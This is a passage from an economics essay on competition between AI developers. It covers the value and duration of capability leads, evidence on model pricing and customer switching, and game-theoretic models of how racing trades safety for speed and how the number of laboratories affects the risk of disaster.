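The median excess of 72% is probably too high an estimate for a handful of AI companies. Small groups overspend less than large ones, and companies make big decisions in teams, which also overspend less than individuals. The stakes are also far larger than in the $8 contest, where someone who overspends by 72% behaves as if winning itself were worth about $6. If the pleasure of winning is worth a fixed sum, it hardly matters in a market worth billions, but it could matter a great deal if it grows with the prize, especially when executives enjoy the victory and investors pay for it. Sheremeta leaves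 open how the value of winning depends on the size of the prize.

Large developers get less practice than the volunteers or the traders. A participant in an experiment may play 30 rounds in an afternoon, and a trading firm can learn from hundreds of races a day in a single share. A developer makes only a few decisions about its largest training runs each year and may wait years to find out whether they paid off. If overspending comes from mistakes, developers have fewer chances to correct it. Traders can also estimate what a race is worth from past trades, whereas nobody knows the value of the prize in AI. Developers that overestimate it could keep overspending for a long time.

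The trading race also shows that a race can be fast with only a few serious competitors, since six firms were enough to bring the winning margin down to millionths of a second. But its remedy would be hard to apply to AI. Investors lose almost nothing if trades wait a tenth of a second, so an exchange can remove the reward for a tiny lead without doing them much harm. Users of AI often benefit from a more capable system whoever builds it, so a rule that made leads worthless would also weaken the incentive to build one.

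## How much a capability lead is worth in the AI market

Most people who use an AI system care about what it can do for them, whether or not anyone else has one as good. But how much they will pay for it depends on what else they could buy. A capability can therefore have absolute value for its users but mostly positional value for the company that sells it.

### Why a weaker rival may stop short

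*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Avner Shaked and John Sutton, 1982) models firms that decide whether to enter a market, then choose their product's quality, then set a price. If two firms offered the same quality, customers would buy whichever product was cheaper, and the firms would undercut each other until neither made a profit. In equilibrium, exactly two firms enter and choose different qualities. One sells a better product to customers who will pay more for it, and the other sells a cheaper product to customers who won't.

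Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, a paper on AI and renewable energy, include a similar game in which two AI developers choose their capabilities and then their prices. Suppose the best system that anyone can build has a quality of 1. The keenest customer would pay 100 for it, and half as much for a quality of 0.5. Other customers would pay less, with every amount down to zero equally common. If one developer offers a quality of 1, Gui and Dai's formulas give these prices and revenues per potential customer:

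| Follower's quality | Leader's price | Follower's price | Leader's revenue | Follower's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No follower | 50 | – | 25 | – |
| 0.5 | 28.6 | 7.1 | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the follower catches up completely, neither developer earns anything. The follower's revenue is highest at a quality of about 0.57, so it would stop there even if further improvement cost nothing. The leader still does best by going to the maximum.

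Gui and Dai conclude that competition can lower the private return to more capability. In their formulas, this is clearly true of the follower, which can never earn more than about 2.1 against this leader. But it isn't true of the leader's last step, from 0.9 to 1, which adds 2.8 to its revenue if the follower stays at 0.5, compared with 2.5 for a developer with no rivals. The leader earns less in total than a monopolist would, but it gains more from this step because the step also widens its lead.

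Gui and Dai found no formula for the capability each developer would choose, so they computed it numerically, with energy costs included. In markets of moderate size, at least one developer kept its capability low enough to run entirely on renewable electricity. In one case, both developers exceeded that level and used fossil power once the market's potential value passed about $170 billion. They call a market of that size plausible because AI investment in the United States reached about $286 billion in 2025, but that figure measures what companies spend rather than what customers would pay.

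In Gui and Dai's main model, a single developer can also go to the limit. Suppose capability x runs from 0 to 1, its market value is 100x², and the energy for it costs 60x. A system at x = 0.5 loses 5 and one at x = 1 earns 40, so the developer builds the most capable system it can. If the value were instead 100x and the energy cost 100x², it would stop at 0.5. The outcome depends on whether value grows at least as fast as energy use. Gui and Dai think it may do so near today's frontier, in which case developers could go to the maximum without any rivalry.

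In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton later asked why a few firms continue to dominate some industries however large those industries grow. He argued that firms in these industries compete through research or advertising, which they pay for once however many customers they have. Suppose a quality of q earns a firm 25q for every million customers and costs 12.5q² to develop. With one million customers, the firm makes the most profit at a quality of 1, which costs 12.5. With two million, it makes the most profit at a quality of 2, which costs 50. Doubling the number of customers therefore quadruples what a newcomer would have to spend to match the firm's quality.

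AI partly fits Sutton's account. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found similar growth on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software makers access to hundreds of models. But most of the newcomers there offered open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The number of companies with closed models, which customers can use only on the developer's terms, stayed at ten from April to December 2025.

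### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

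If being ahead were worth 10 a year, seven weeks of it would be worth about 1.3. A lead that short earns little unless it has a lasting effect, such as customers who stay. But Epoch AI counts leads by model, so a lead also ends when a company replaces its own model with a better one. A company could therefore stay ahead for a year through a series of releases. The count also doesn't measure how far ahead each model was. Closely matched rivals often race hardest, so short leads don't mean that developers are racing less intensely.

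Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap is 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

An open-weight model can lower a leader's income even if no customer switches to it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that such models limit what closed providers can charge, because customers could credibly leave. The time open-weight models take to catch up therefore gives a rough idea of how long a developer can charge extra for a new capability. It doesn't show how much extra customers would pay during that time, and a model that matches another on benchmarks may still be less reliable in practice.

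### The price of a fixed capability

Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text roughly as long as a short word. Demirer and colleagues tracked the lowest price on OpenRouter for models at each level of benchmark performance. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, gives a pricing figure for models as capable as GPT-4. The OECD's price index covers language models generally and adjusts for their quality. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) instead tracks prices within market tiers, whose models improve over time.

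| Source | What it measures | Fall in price | Equivalent fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level, over two years | About 99.9% | 97% |
| Toulouse School of Economics | GPT-4-level capability, first 16 months | About 90% | 82% |
| OECD | Quality-adjusted index, January 2024 to April 2026 | Nearly 80% | 51% |
| Du | Economy models | Half every 1.10 years | 47% |
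| Du | Mid-tier models | Half every 1.55 years | 36% |

The lowest price falls fastest because a single cheap model can bring it down, while many customers keep paying more for others. All the measures imply that a capability quickly loses most of its market price. They don't show how much of the fall comes from rivalry, because better chips and methods also make models cheaper to run, and even a monopolist would pass on some of that saving. Separating the two effects would require knowing developers' profit margins on each model.

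As AI capability became cheaper, customers bought better models instead of paying less per token, which suggests that they value the improvement. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed fairly steady through 2025, while the capability of the median token bought rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index of benchmark results. The OECD adds that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens per task, so a task can cost more even as the price per token falls.

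### What customers do when a better model appears

The best model does not win all the customers. On OpenRouter in December 2025, 90% of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, although the best available model scored above 0.7. Token share understates the frontier's share of revenue, because the best models usually cost more per token.

Benchmark scores alone also explain little of the variation in prices, only about 10% in Demirer and colleagues' comparison of 152 models. A model that scored ten points higher on a 100-point scale cost about 48% more. An open-weight model cost nearly 90% less than a closed one with the same score, context length and support for reasoning. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in capability, or that customers may also pay for a trusted brand, privacy and support. Developers of closed models also rarely cut their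 prices after launch, whereas equally good rivals in Shaked and Sutton's economic model would start a price war.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at use in the 20 days before and after big releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of the main rival models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, seemed to bring in new demand. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, which summarises a workshop where Fradkin presented this research, concludes that new models seldom draw demand from other developers' customers.

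That conclusion may hold only in the short run. Use of OpenRouter was growing fast, so a rival could lose new customers to a release without losing any existing ones. Market shares did shift a lot over several months. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's later rose above 40%, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing Grok Code Fast 1 in August. The ten most used models in December 2025 had about 60% of the market, and none of them existed in February.

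More than half of the customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service used only one model in a given month, and most of the rest gave more than 90% of their work to a single model. Competition for each customer can therefore be close to winner-takes-all while the market as a whole remains divided, because different customers choose different models. A small improvement would then win over only the customers who were nearly indifferent between two models. The Azure data end in June 2025 and cover mostly OpenAI's models, so many of these choices were between one OpenAI model and another.

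Better evidence on decisiveness would come from how customers respond when one developer's price changes relative to another's. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1% price rise reduces use by about 1.1% among companies that host the same open-weight model. Surprisingly, even these hosts don't lose nearly all their customers to a slightly cheaper competitor. But the estimate comes from day-to-day price changes, and OpenRouter chooses the host for some requests. We can't infer from it how many customers would leave Anthropic for a cheaper or better OpenAI model.

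More recent figures suggest that customers switch when the price gap is large enough. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study in which closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, at an average of $1.86 per million tokens against $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had 23% of the traffic. The two shares aren't exactly comparable, because the later one leaves out other closed models, and Demirer and colleagues put closed models' share as low as 55% in August 2025, but 23% is still far lower. Those four laboratories' total use kept rising over the same period, so a developer in a growing market can lose much of its share and still sell more.

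OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market. Its customers are mostly young companies and software developers, and it makes changing models unusually easy. A bank that has built its systems around one model, or a person who has used the same chatbot for two years, would probably need a larger improvement before switching.

### Good enough or best

How much a lead is worth depends heavily on the task. On OpenRouter in late 2025, the models people used had an average score of 0.32 for translation and 0.37 for trivia, but 0.47 for science and 0.51 for programming. Translation customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, and most of them seem to have little use for a better model once a translation is good enough. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) allows for this with a demand curve where each improvement in quality can add less than the one before.

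*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that businesses pay high prices for critical work, while hobbyists choose cheap models. An economic model from the Toulouse School of Economics predicts a similar split, in which customers who gain little from AI take cheap open-weight models and those who gain most stay with premium ones. The seller of a premium model would do best to lower its prices for the customers in between, who are the most tempted to leave.

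A small improvement in reliability can be very valuable on long tasks. If an agent has to complete 100 steps without a mistake, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in about 37% of attempts, while one that is right 98% of the time succeeds in only 13%. A programmer would pay much more for the first model even if every other programmer had it too, so its value to the programmer is absolute. But once a rival offers an equally reliable model, the first model's developer can no longer charge much extra.

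In other tasks, users compete directly, so what counts is having a better model than someone else:

- In trading, as in the race for stale quotes, an excellent forecast may be worthless if another fund acted on it first.
- In cybersecurity, an attacker wants to find a software fault before the defender fixes it. Epoch AI reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had already used the model to find and fix faults before its public release.
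- In research, the first team usually gets the patent or the credit for a discovery. A team that reaches the same result a month later may get almost nothing, even if its model was nearly as good.

Disclosures rose soon after a large advance in capability, but the timing doesn't prove that the model caused the rise, since more people may also have been looking for faults. The rise doesn't show how much the lead itself was worth, either. The repairs are valuable regardless of who is ahead, and the lead gave defenders time to make them before attackers had similar tools.

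Users in such contests may pay a high price for a small lead, and their rivalry then adds to the positional value of the developer's model. The same can happen in ordinary business if a software company buys the best coding model because its competitors have it. OpenRouter's categories don't separate these purchases from others. "Finance", for example, could mean trading against other funds or summarising accounts. So the market data don't show what share of AI revenue comes from tasks in which only the best model wins.

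### What high spending can and cannot show

The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to the OECD, which cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. By comparison, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates in a podcast interview (Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*) that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026.

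The difference between the two figures doesn't measure the waste from racing, because the capital spending covers buildings and equipment that last for years, some of it for purposes other than generative AI. If all of the $660 billion went to AI and the assets lasted five years, the cost would be $132 billion a year, before electricity and staff. That is still more than customers were paying, even without counting what the companies built in earlier years, so the investment makes sense only if they expect much higher income later. They might expect it from a larger market, from beating their rivals, or both.

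Two developers could even have identical accounts when one gets all its revenue from a contest with a rival and the other has no rivals. Suppose the first competes with an equal rival for a prize of 100, which they split in proportion to their spending. It spends 25 and receives 50 in revenue. The second receives 10√x in revenue when it spends x, so it also does best to spend 25 and receives 50.

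The difference would appear if the first developer's rival suddenly cut its spending from 25 to 10. The first developer's revenue would rise from 50 to 71 without any change in its own system, whereas no such event could affect the second. A similar test in the AI market would use an event that weakens one developer for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a failed training run or a long outage. Records of each customer's spending with every developer, over a year or more, would show how much of the lost business went to rivals and how much disappeared. Ordinary releases are less useful because customers may expect them and developers may time them to match demand.

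Estimating how decisive spending is would also require data on each developer's revenue and development costs. If a developer that spent twice as much as its rival earned 2.8 times as much, and nothing else differed, *a* would be about 1.5. But successful developers have more money to spend, so the comparison would have to use changes in spending that earlier sales didn't cause, such as those caused by an unexpected chip shortage.

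None of this would show by itself whether a rival's progress changes how capable a model a developer builds, as well as what it earns. Testing that would require comparing a developer's plans for its next training run before and after unexpected news about a rival. If news that a rival had fallen behind led the developer to postpone a larger model it could still afford to build, that would be evidence that it had wanted the extra capability mainly to compete. If it kept to the same schedule, the extra capability was probably worth building anyway, at least while the rival remained a possible threat.

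## Choosing how far to go when a disaster would hit everyone

In most of the contests so far, a developer that goes too far loses only its own money. Tan's race to AGI added a disaster that would hit both developers, but they could choose only whether to deploy first, so the size of the disaster didn't affect their choice. It does matter when developers choose how much danger to accept. Fear of disaster can then keep them from building the most capable AI they can, even if more capability costs them nothing.

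### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

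A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ (mu). If μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill and a little carelessness can decide the race.

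In the first case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, because the AI succeeds with probability s and success is worth e more to the team if the AI is its own. But with n teams, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now 0.01 more likely to fail. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if this exceeds 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, so half of such races end in disaster.

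If each team knows only its own skill, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they seldom win, so they give up little by planning to be careless if they win.

If everyone's skill is public, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ (delta). The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, and this stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e, where e is enmity. So the leader lowers its safety to that level. With a margin of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

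The risk of disaster with two teams, from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas:

| Enmity | μ | No team knows any skill | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Public knowledge is usually worse than private knowledge when skill matters a lot, because two strong teams that discover they are closely matched will both cut safety. With private knowledge, a careless team wins only if all its rivals are weak too.

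These results assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by using the difference rule described earlier, in which k measures decisiveness. When two states know nothing about their skills, and μ and enmity are both 1, each chooses a safety of 0.5 if the higher score always wins, about 0.69 if k is 5, and complete safety if k is below about 2.4.

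Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In less decisive races, the drop in competition between states that learn they are far apart outweighs the rise between states that learn they are close. One of their historical examples also suggests that knowing a rival will fall short can reduce competition. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

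Sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner gives away half, and firms value donated money at 60% of what it would be worth to the winner. Enmity of 1 then works like enmity of 0.625. With two firms, μ at 1 and skills public, the average risk of disaster falls from 67% to 49%. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.28, because the greater chance of survival is worth more than the donation. This works only if the firms believe the promise, and a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

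### One threshold for everyone

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose how carefully to build an AI, and only one AI gets built. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player chooses how powerful its technology will be, and every player ends up with a version of it. Polborn's model is closer to the question of how much capability rivals choose.

Each of N players picks a level x, from 0 up to a ceiling. Polborn suggests that for AI, x could measure what a system is allowed to do independently. If the highest x reaches a threshold that nobody knows, a disaster occurs and every player loses 1. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize under Tullock's rule with exponent a. The winner gets π (pi) and the others get nothing, so a π of 0.1 means that winning is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a disaster.

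If m is the highest level anyone chooses, F(m) is the probability of disaster, and S is the sum of every player's xᵃ, then player i's expected payoff is

(1 − F(m)) · πᵢxᵢᵃ/S − F(m).

A player below the highest level can raise x without adding danger, since the danger depends only on m. This increases its chance of winning, so it always wants to catch up. In any equilibrium without randomising, every player is therefore at the same level, however differently they value winning.

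For the same reason, everyone going to the ceiling is always an equilibrium. If the others are at the ceiling, a player that holds back reduces its chance of winning the prize without making anyone safer.

A lower common level holds only if no player wants to go above it. Going above it adds the same risk and the same chance of winning whichever player does it, but the player with the highest π cares most about winning. So the level holds if that player is willing to stay at it and fails otherwise, however cautious the others are.

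### When a lower level holds

Suppose everyone is at the same level and one player goes 1% higher. Its share of the prize rises by about a(N − 1)/N² percentage points, which is a/4 with two players. The probability of survival falls by ε(x) per cent, where ε is what Polborn calls the survival elasticity. If survival falls from 60% to 58.8%, a fall of 2%, the elasticity is 2. The player puts 1 + π/N at risk, where 1 is the loss from disaster and π/N is its expected share of the prize.

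The step doesn't pay if

((N − 1)/N²) · aπ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε(x),

where π is that of the player who most wants to win. Suppose π is 0.1 and the elasticity is 0.1. With two players, the left side is about 0.024a, so the level can't hold once a exceeds about 4.2. With five players, it is about 0.016a, and the limit is about 6.4.

The limit on a is much lower if even one player is keener. Suppose one of two players has a π of 0.02 and the other a π of 0.3. Two players with a π of 0.02 would hold the level until a reached about 20, but this pair would hold it only until a reached about 1.5.

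This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it tests only very small steps. A player might lose by going 1% higher and still gain by going 20% higher. The full condition is that, for every level y above x,

(1 − F(x))π/N − F(x) ≥ (1 − F(y)) · πyᵃ/((N − 1)xᵃ + yᵃ) − F(y).

For example, suppose that risk rises in proportion to the level and that there are five players at an elasticity of 0.1, where the risk of disaster is about 9%. If a is 6.3, the level passes the test for small steps. But a player that goes 10% higher raises its chance of winning, given survival, from 20% to 31%, while the risk of disaster rises only to 10%. If disaster has a payoff of −100, the player's expected payoff improves slightly, from −7.27 to −7.18. When the test covers jumps of any size, the limit on a for five players is about 5.5 instead of 6.4. For two players it stays at 4.2.

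### Why fear of disaster may not be enough

Players who would lose ten times as much from a disaster as they would gain from winning can still keep going, because each compares the small risk added by one more step with the large share of the prize that the step would win in a decisive contest. If winning were worth only a hundredth of the loss from disaster, two players at an elasticity of 0.1 would still go further once a exceeded about 40. Polborn shows that for any positive value of winning, the ceiling is the only equilibrium once a is high enough.

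Suppose again that risk rises in proportion to the level, with two players and a π of 0.1. In the safest equilibrium, the risk of disaster is 2.3% if a is 1, 6.7% if a is 3 and 42% if a is 30. In the last case, each player has an expected payoff of about −39 on a scale where disaster costs 100. If both had stopped near zero, each could have expected about 5. A single developer would take no risk at all, because it would win the prize anyway. (This assumes that the prize doesn't grow with capability.)

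In this example, the risk the players end up running also doesn't depend on how dangerous each unit of capability is. If safety research halved the danger at every level, the players would go twice as far and run the same risk as before, unless they reached the ceiling first. This happens because the risk rises in a straight line from zero. It may not happen if risk rises differently, but the example shows how competition can cancel out an improvement in safety.

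Rivals may not even stay at a level they all know to be safe. If the risk rises gradually from zero above that level, the first small step adds almost no risk but still wins a larger share of the prize, so one of them takes it. A sharp jump in risk just above the safe level would deter that step much better.

### Two rivals or many

In Polborn's model, more competitors mean less danger. With more players, a small step wins less of the prize, but a disaster is just as bad for the player that causes it. He concludes that if π is at most 1, the safest equilibrium is riskiest with two players and becomes safer as others join.

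Armstrong and colleagues find the opposite in most cases. With enmity at 1, μ at 2 and no knowledge of skills, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%. In their model, a team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins. Each team is less likely to win in a larger field, but a given cut in safety still adds the same amount to its chance of winning. They find an exception when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

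Polborn's proof relies on the condition for small steps, and allowing larger jumps weakens the result. The table shows the risk of disaster in the safest equilibrium when risk rises in proportion to the level, π is 0.1, and there is room below the ceiling.

| Players | a = 3, small steps only | a = 3, any step | a = 30, small steps only | a = 30, any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
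| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

The risk still falls as players join, but in the more decisive contest it falls much less than the condition for small steps implies. With many players, each starts with a small share of the prize, so each has more to gain from a jump large enough to win most of it.

A different pattern of risk can reverse the result. Suppose a level of 1 is safe, the risk rises steeply to 4% just above it and then hardly increases, and the ceiling is 1.5. Let a be 5, and let winning be worth 10 and a disaster be worth −100. With two players, if one stays at 1, staying is worth 5 to the other and jumping to the ceiling is worth about 4.5, so both stay. With five players, if the other four stay at 1, staying is worth 2 and jumping is worth about 2.3, so they no longer all stay. Whether adding players makes the race safer therefore depends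 on whether the risk keeps growing with capability or comes mostly at one point.

### If restraint saves money

In Polborn's main model, the ceiling is always an equilibrium because raising x is free. He notes that the results change if x is a costly investment. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, with proportional shares and a ceiling of 45, a developer's best response to a rival at 45 is only about 19 if the risk of disaster there is 10%. Cutting back doesn't make the world any safer, but it saves the developer money. The highest level that both developers can hold is 25 times the probability of survival at that level, which is well below the ceiling.

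When capability is costly, players may also choose different levels of it. Polborn expects players who care much less about winning to stay below those who care most, because catching up is no longer free.

Both versions describe part of AI development. Training a larger model is expensive, so a developer may stop because of the expense before it would stop out of fear of disaster. But once a developer has the model, letting it act for longer without human approval may cost nothing, and skipping a month of safety tests saves money. The free version better fits decisions like these, in which rivals seem most likely to push one another to the maximum.

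### If each developer can cause its own disaster

The model also assumes a single threshold, so a developer slightly behind the leader adds no danger. This assumption makes sense if the danger depends only on the technology itself, such as whether an atomic explosion can ignite the atmosphere, the Manhattan Project example that Polborn opens with. It makes less sense if each developer might separately make a mistake that causes a disaster, such as a fault in how it trains its own system.

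Suppose each developer has its own independent threshold, and any one failure destroys everyone. A developer below the leader then adds danger by catching up, and one at the ceiling can reduce the danger by stepping back. The ceiling is no longer an equilibrium if the last steps towards it are risky enough. But the total risk can be higher than under a common threshold, because each developer is a separate source of failure. With proportional shares, a π of 0.1 and risk rising in proportion to each developer's level, two developers run a combined risk of about 4.6%, compared with 2.3% under a common threshold. With five, it is 7.5% compared with 1.5%. Adding developers now raises the total risk, as it does in several other models.

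Emery-Xu and colleagues find something similar when they let both the winner's and the loser's choices affect safety. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence grows, because each state's safety efforts then partly benefit its rival, and each leaves more of the effort to the other.

Polborn's players also agree on how likely a disaster is at each level, but the Manhattan Project scientists did not. Hans Bethe was convinced there was no danger to the atmosphere, while others were less sure. Arthur Compton said he would stop if the chance of disaster was above about three in a million, a precision Polborn calls "pure fantasy". If AI developers disagree in this way, the one that sees the least danger in going further can set the level for all of them, even if it values winning no more than the others do.

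### Can rivals settle on the safest equilibrium?

When a level below the ceiling can be an equilibrium, it is usually one of many. With two players, π = 0.1, a = 3 and risk proportional to the level, any level with a risk of at least 6.7%, up to the ceiling, is an equilibrium if both players choose it. All players prefer the safest equilibrium, but each wants to choose it only if the others do.

The case for optimism goes back to Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which studied public goods where everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. It showed that people undersupply such goods much less than ordinary public goods, because anyone who fails to contribute spoils the result for themselves too. In Polborn's model, the least restrained player is the weakest link, and Polborn cites Hirshleifer's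 view that the best equilibrium is the natural one to settle on. If players choose in turn, only the safest equilibrium remains, because the first can choose the restrained level knowing that the next will see it and have no reason to go higher.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) ran experiments in which people moved in turn and found strong support for the theory.

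When people choose at the same time, they often fail to coordinate on the choice that would earn everyone the most. *Do we all coordinate in the long run?* (Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe, 2023) reports an experiment in which 78 groups of four played a game where each person chose an effort from 1 to 7. In the low-stakes version, each person earned 0.90 Danish kroner a round if all chose 7, and 0.60 if all chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another chose 1 got nothing. Only seven groups ended up with everyone at 7. Most groups began with middling efforts and drifted down, and neither playing 50 rounds instead of 10 nor raising the stakes fivefold made any difference.

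AI developers would have a stronger reason to coordinate than these volunteers, who earned only 50% more in the best equilibrium than in the worst. The higher-stakes version of the experiment multiplied both amounts by five, so it didn't test what happens when the worst equilibrium is a catastrophe. Frontier developers may also be fewer than the people in these groups, and Gärtner and colleagues note that smaller groups coordinate better. Two rivals could therefore be the most likely to reach their best equilibrium, even if that equilibrium is riskier in Polborn's model than the best one for any larger group.

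Developers also start from low capability and work up, so they reach the safest equilibrium first and could stop there if they all judged the risk correctly. But going too far by mistake is hard to undo. Suppose two developers could both stay at a capability level with a risk of 6.7%, but one misjudges the danger and moves to a level with a risk of 10%. The other then loses by staying behind and gains by catching up, which adds no further danger. Once both are there, neither benefits from stepping back alone, so the new level is also an equilibrium.

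## How the number of laboratories changes their speed

When another developer joins a race, the others have one more rival to beat, but each has a smaller chance of winning. The newcomer makes the race more dangerous in most of Armstrong and colleagues' cases but safer in Polborn's model. Two models from 2026 cover in more detail how the number of developers affects their speed.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

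Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms with limited resources. Spending more on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first but leaves less for safety. They find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does.

For example, suppose several firms have equal resources, and each firm's chance of reaching AGI first is proportional to what it spends on speed. The chance that the winner's AGI causes a disaster equals the share of its resources it spent on speed, so a winner that spent 30% on speed has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The winner gains 100 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses 50 if there is one.

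If a firm raises its spending on speed by 1%, its AGI becomes 1% more dangerous, for example going from a risk of 30% to 30.3%. That is true however many rivals it has. But its chance of winning rises by about 0.5% if it has one rival and by 0.8% if it has four, because its own spending is then a smaller part of the total. With N firms and a disaster risk of d, the gain and the loss balance when

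((N − 1)/N) · 100(1 − d) = 150d.

The 150 is the prize that a disaster would destroy plus the 50 that it would cost the winner.

| Firms | Resources spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Each firm's average payoff when somebody reaches AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25 |
| 3 | 30.8% | 7.7 |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0 |
| 5 | 34.8% | −4.3 |
| 6 | 35.7% | −7.1 |

With five or more firms, each would be better off if nobody reached AGI, but they all keep racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size of this kind in their model. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the example, a firm that left a race of five would have no chance of the prize and would still face a 33% chance of losing 50. Its average payoff would be −16.7, compared with −4.3 if it stayed. Tan's developers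 deploy AGI at an expected loss for much the same reason.

The critical number depends heavily on the payoffs. If each firm lost 25 in a disaster instead of 50, the average payoff would reach zero at six firms instead of four. If each lost 500, three firms would be too many.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster.

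The same reversal occurs in the example if the firms discount the future and AGI comes sooner when they spend more on speed. With two firms, each expects to gain from AGI, so each is impatient for it as well as eager to win. More resources bring AGI closer anyway, so impatience matters less and both firms spend a smaller fraction on speed. With six firms, each expects to lose from AGI, so each holds back a little in the hope of postponing it. When everyone has more resources, each firm holds back less, because the others will reach AGI soon whatever it does. Suppose the discount rate is 10% a year and a firm working alone and spending everything on speed would take five years on average to reach AGI. Doubling everyone's resources then lowers the risk from 29.7% to 28.3% with two firms, leaves it at 33.3% with four, and raises it from 35.2% to 35.4% with six.

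A limit on computing power would delay AGI but could make it more dangerous when only a few firms are racing. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, a new competitor can also make the race safer, such as a government project that puts safety before speed and leads private firms to be more careful. Firms in the model also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure on each of them to neglect safety.

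### What a month of delay is worth

In a larger race, each developer may also bear less of the danger that its own speed adds. In an unreviewed preprint, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much this matters compared with the wish to win.

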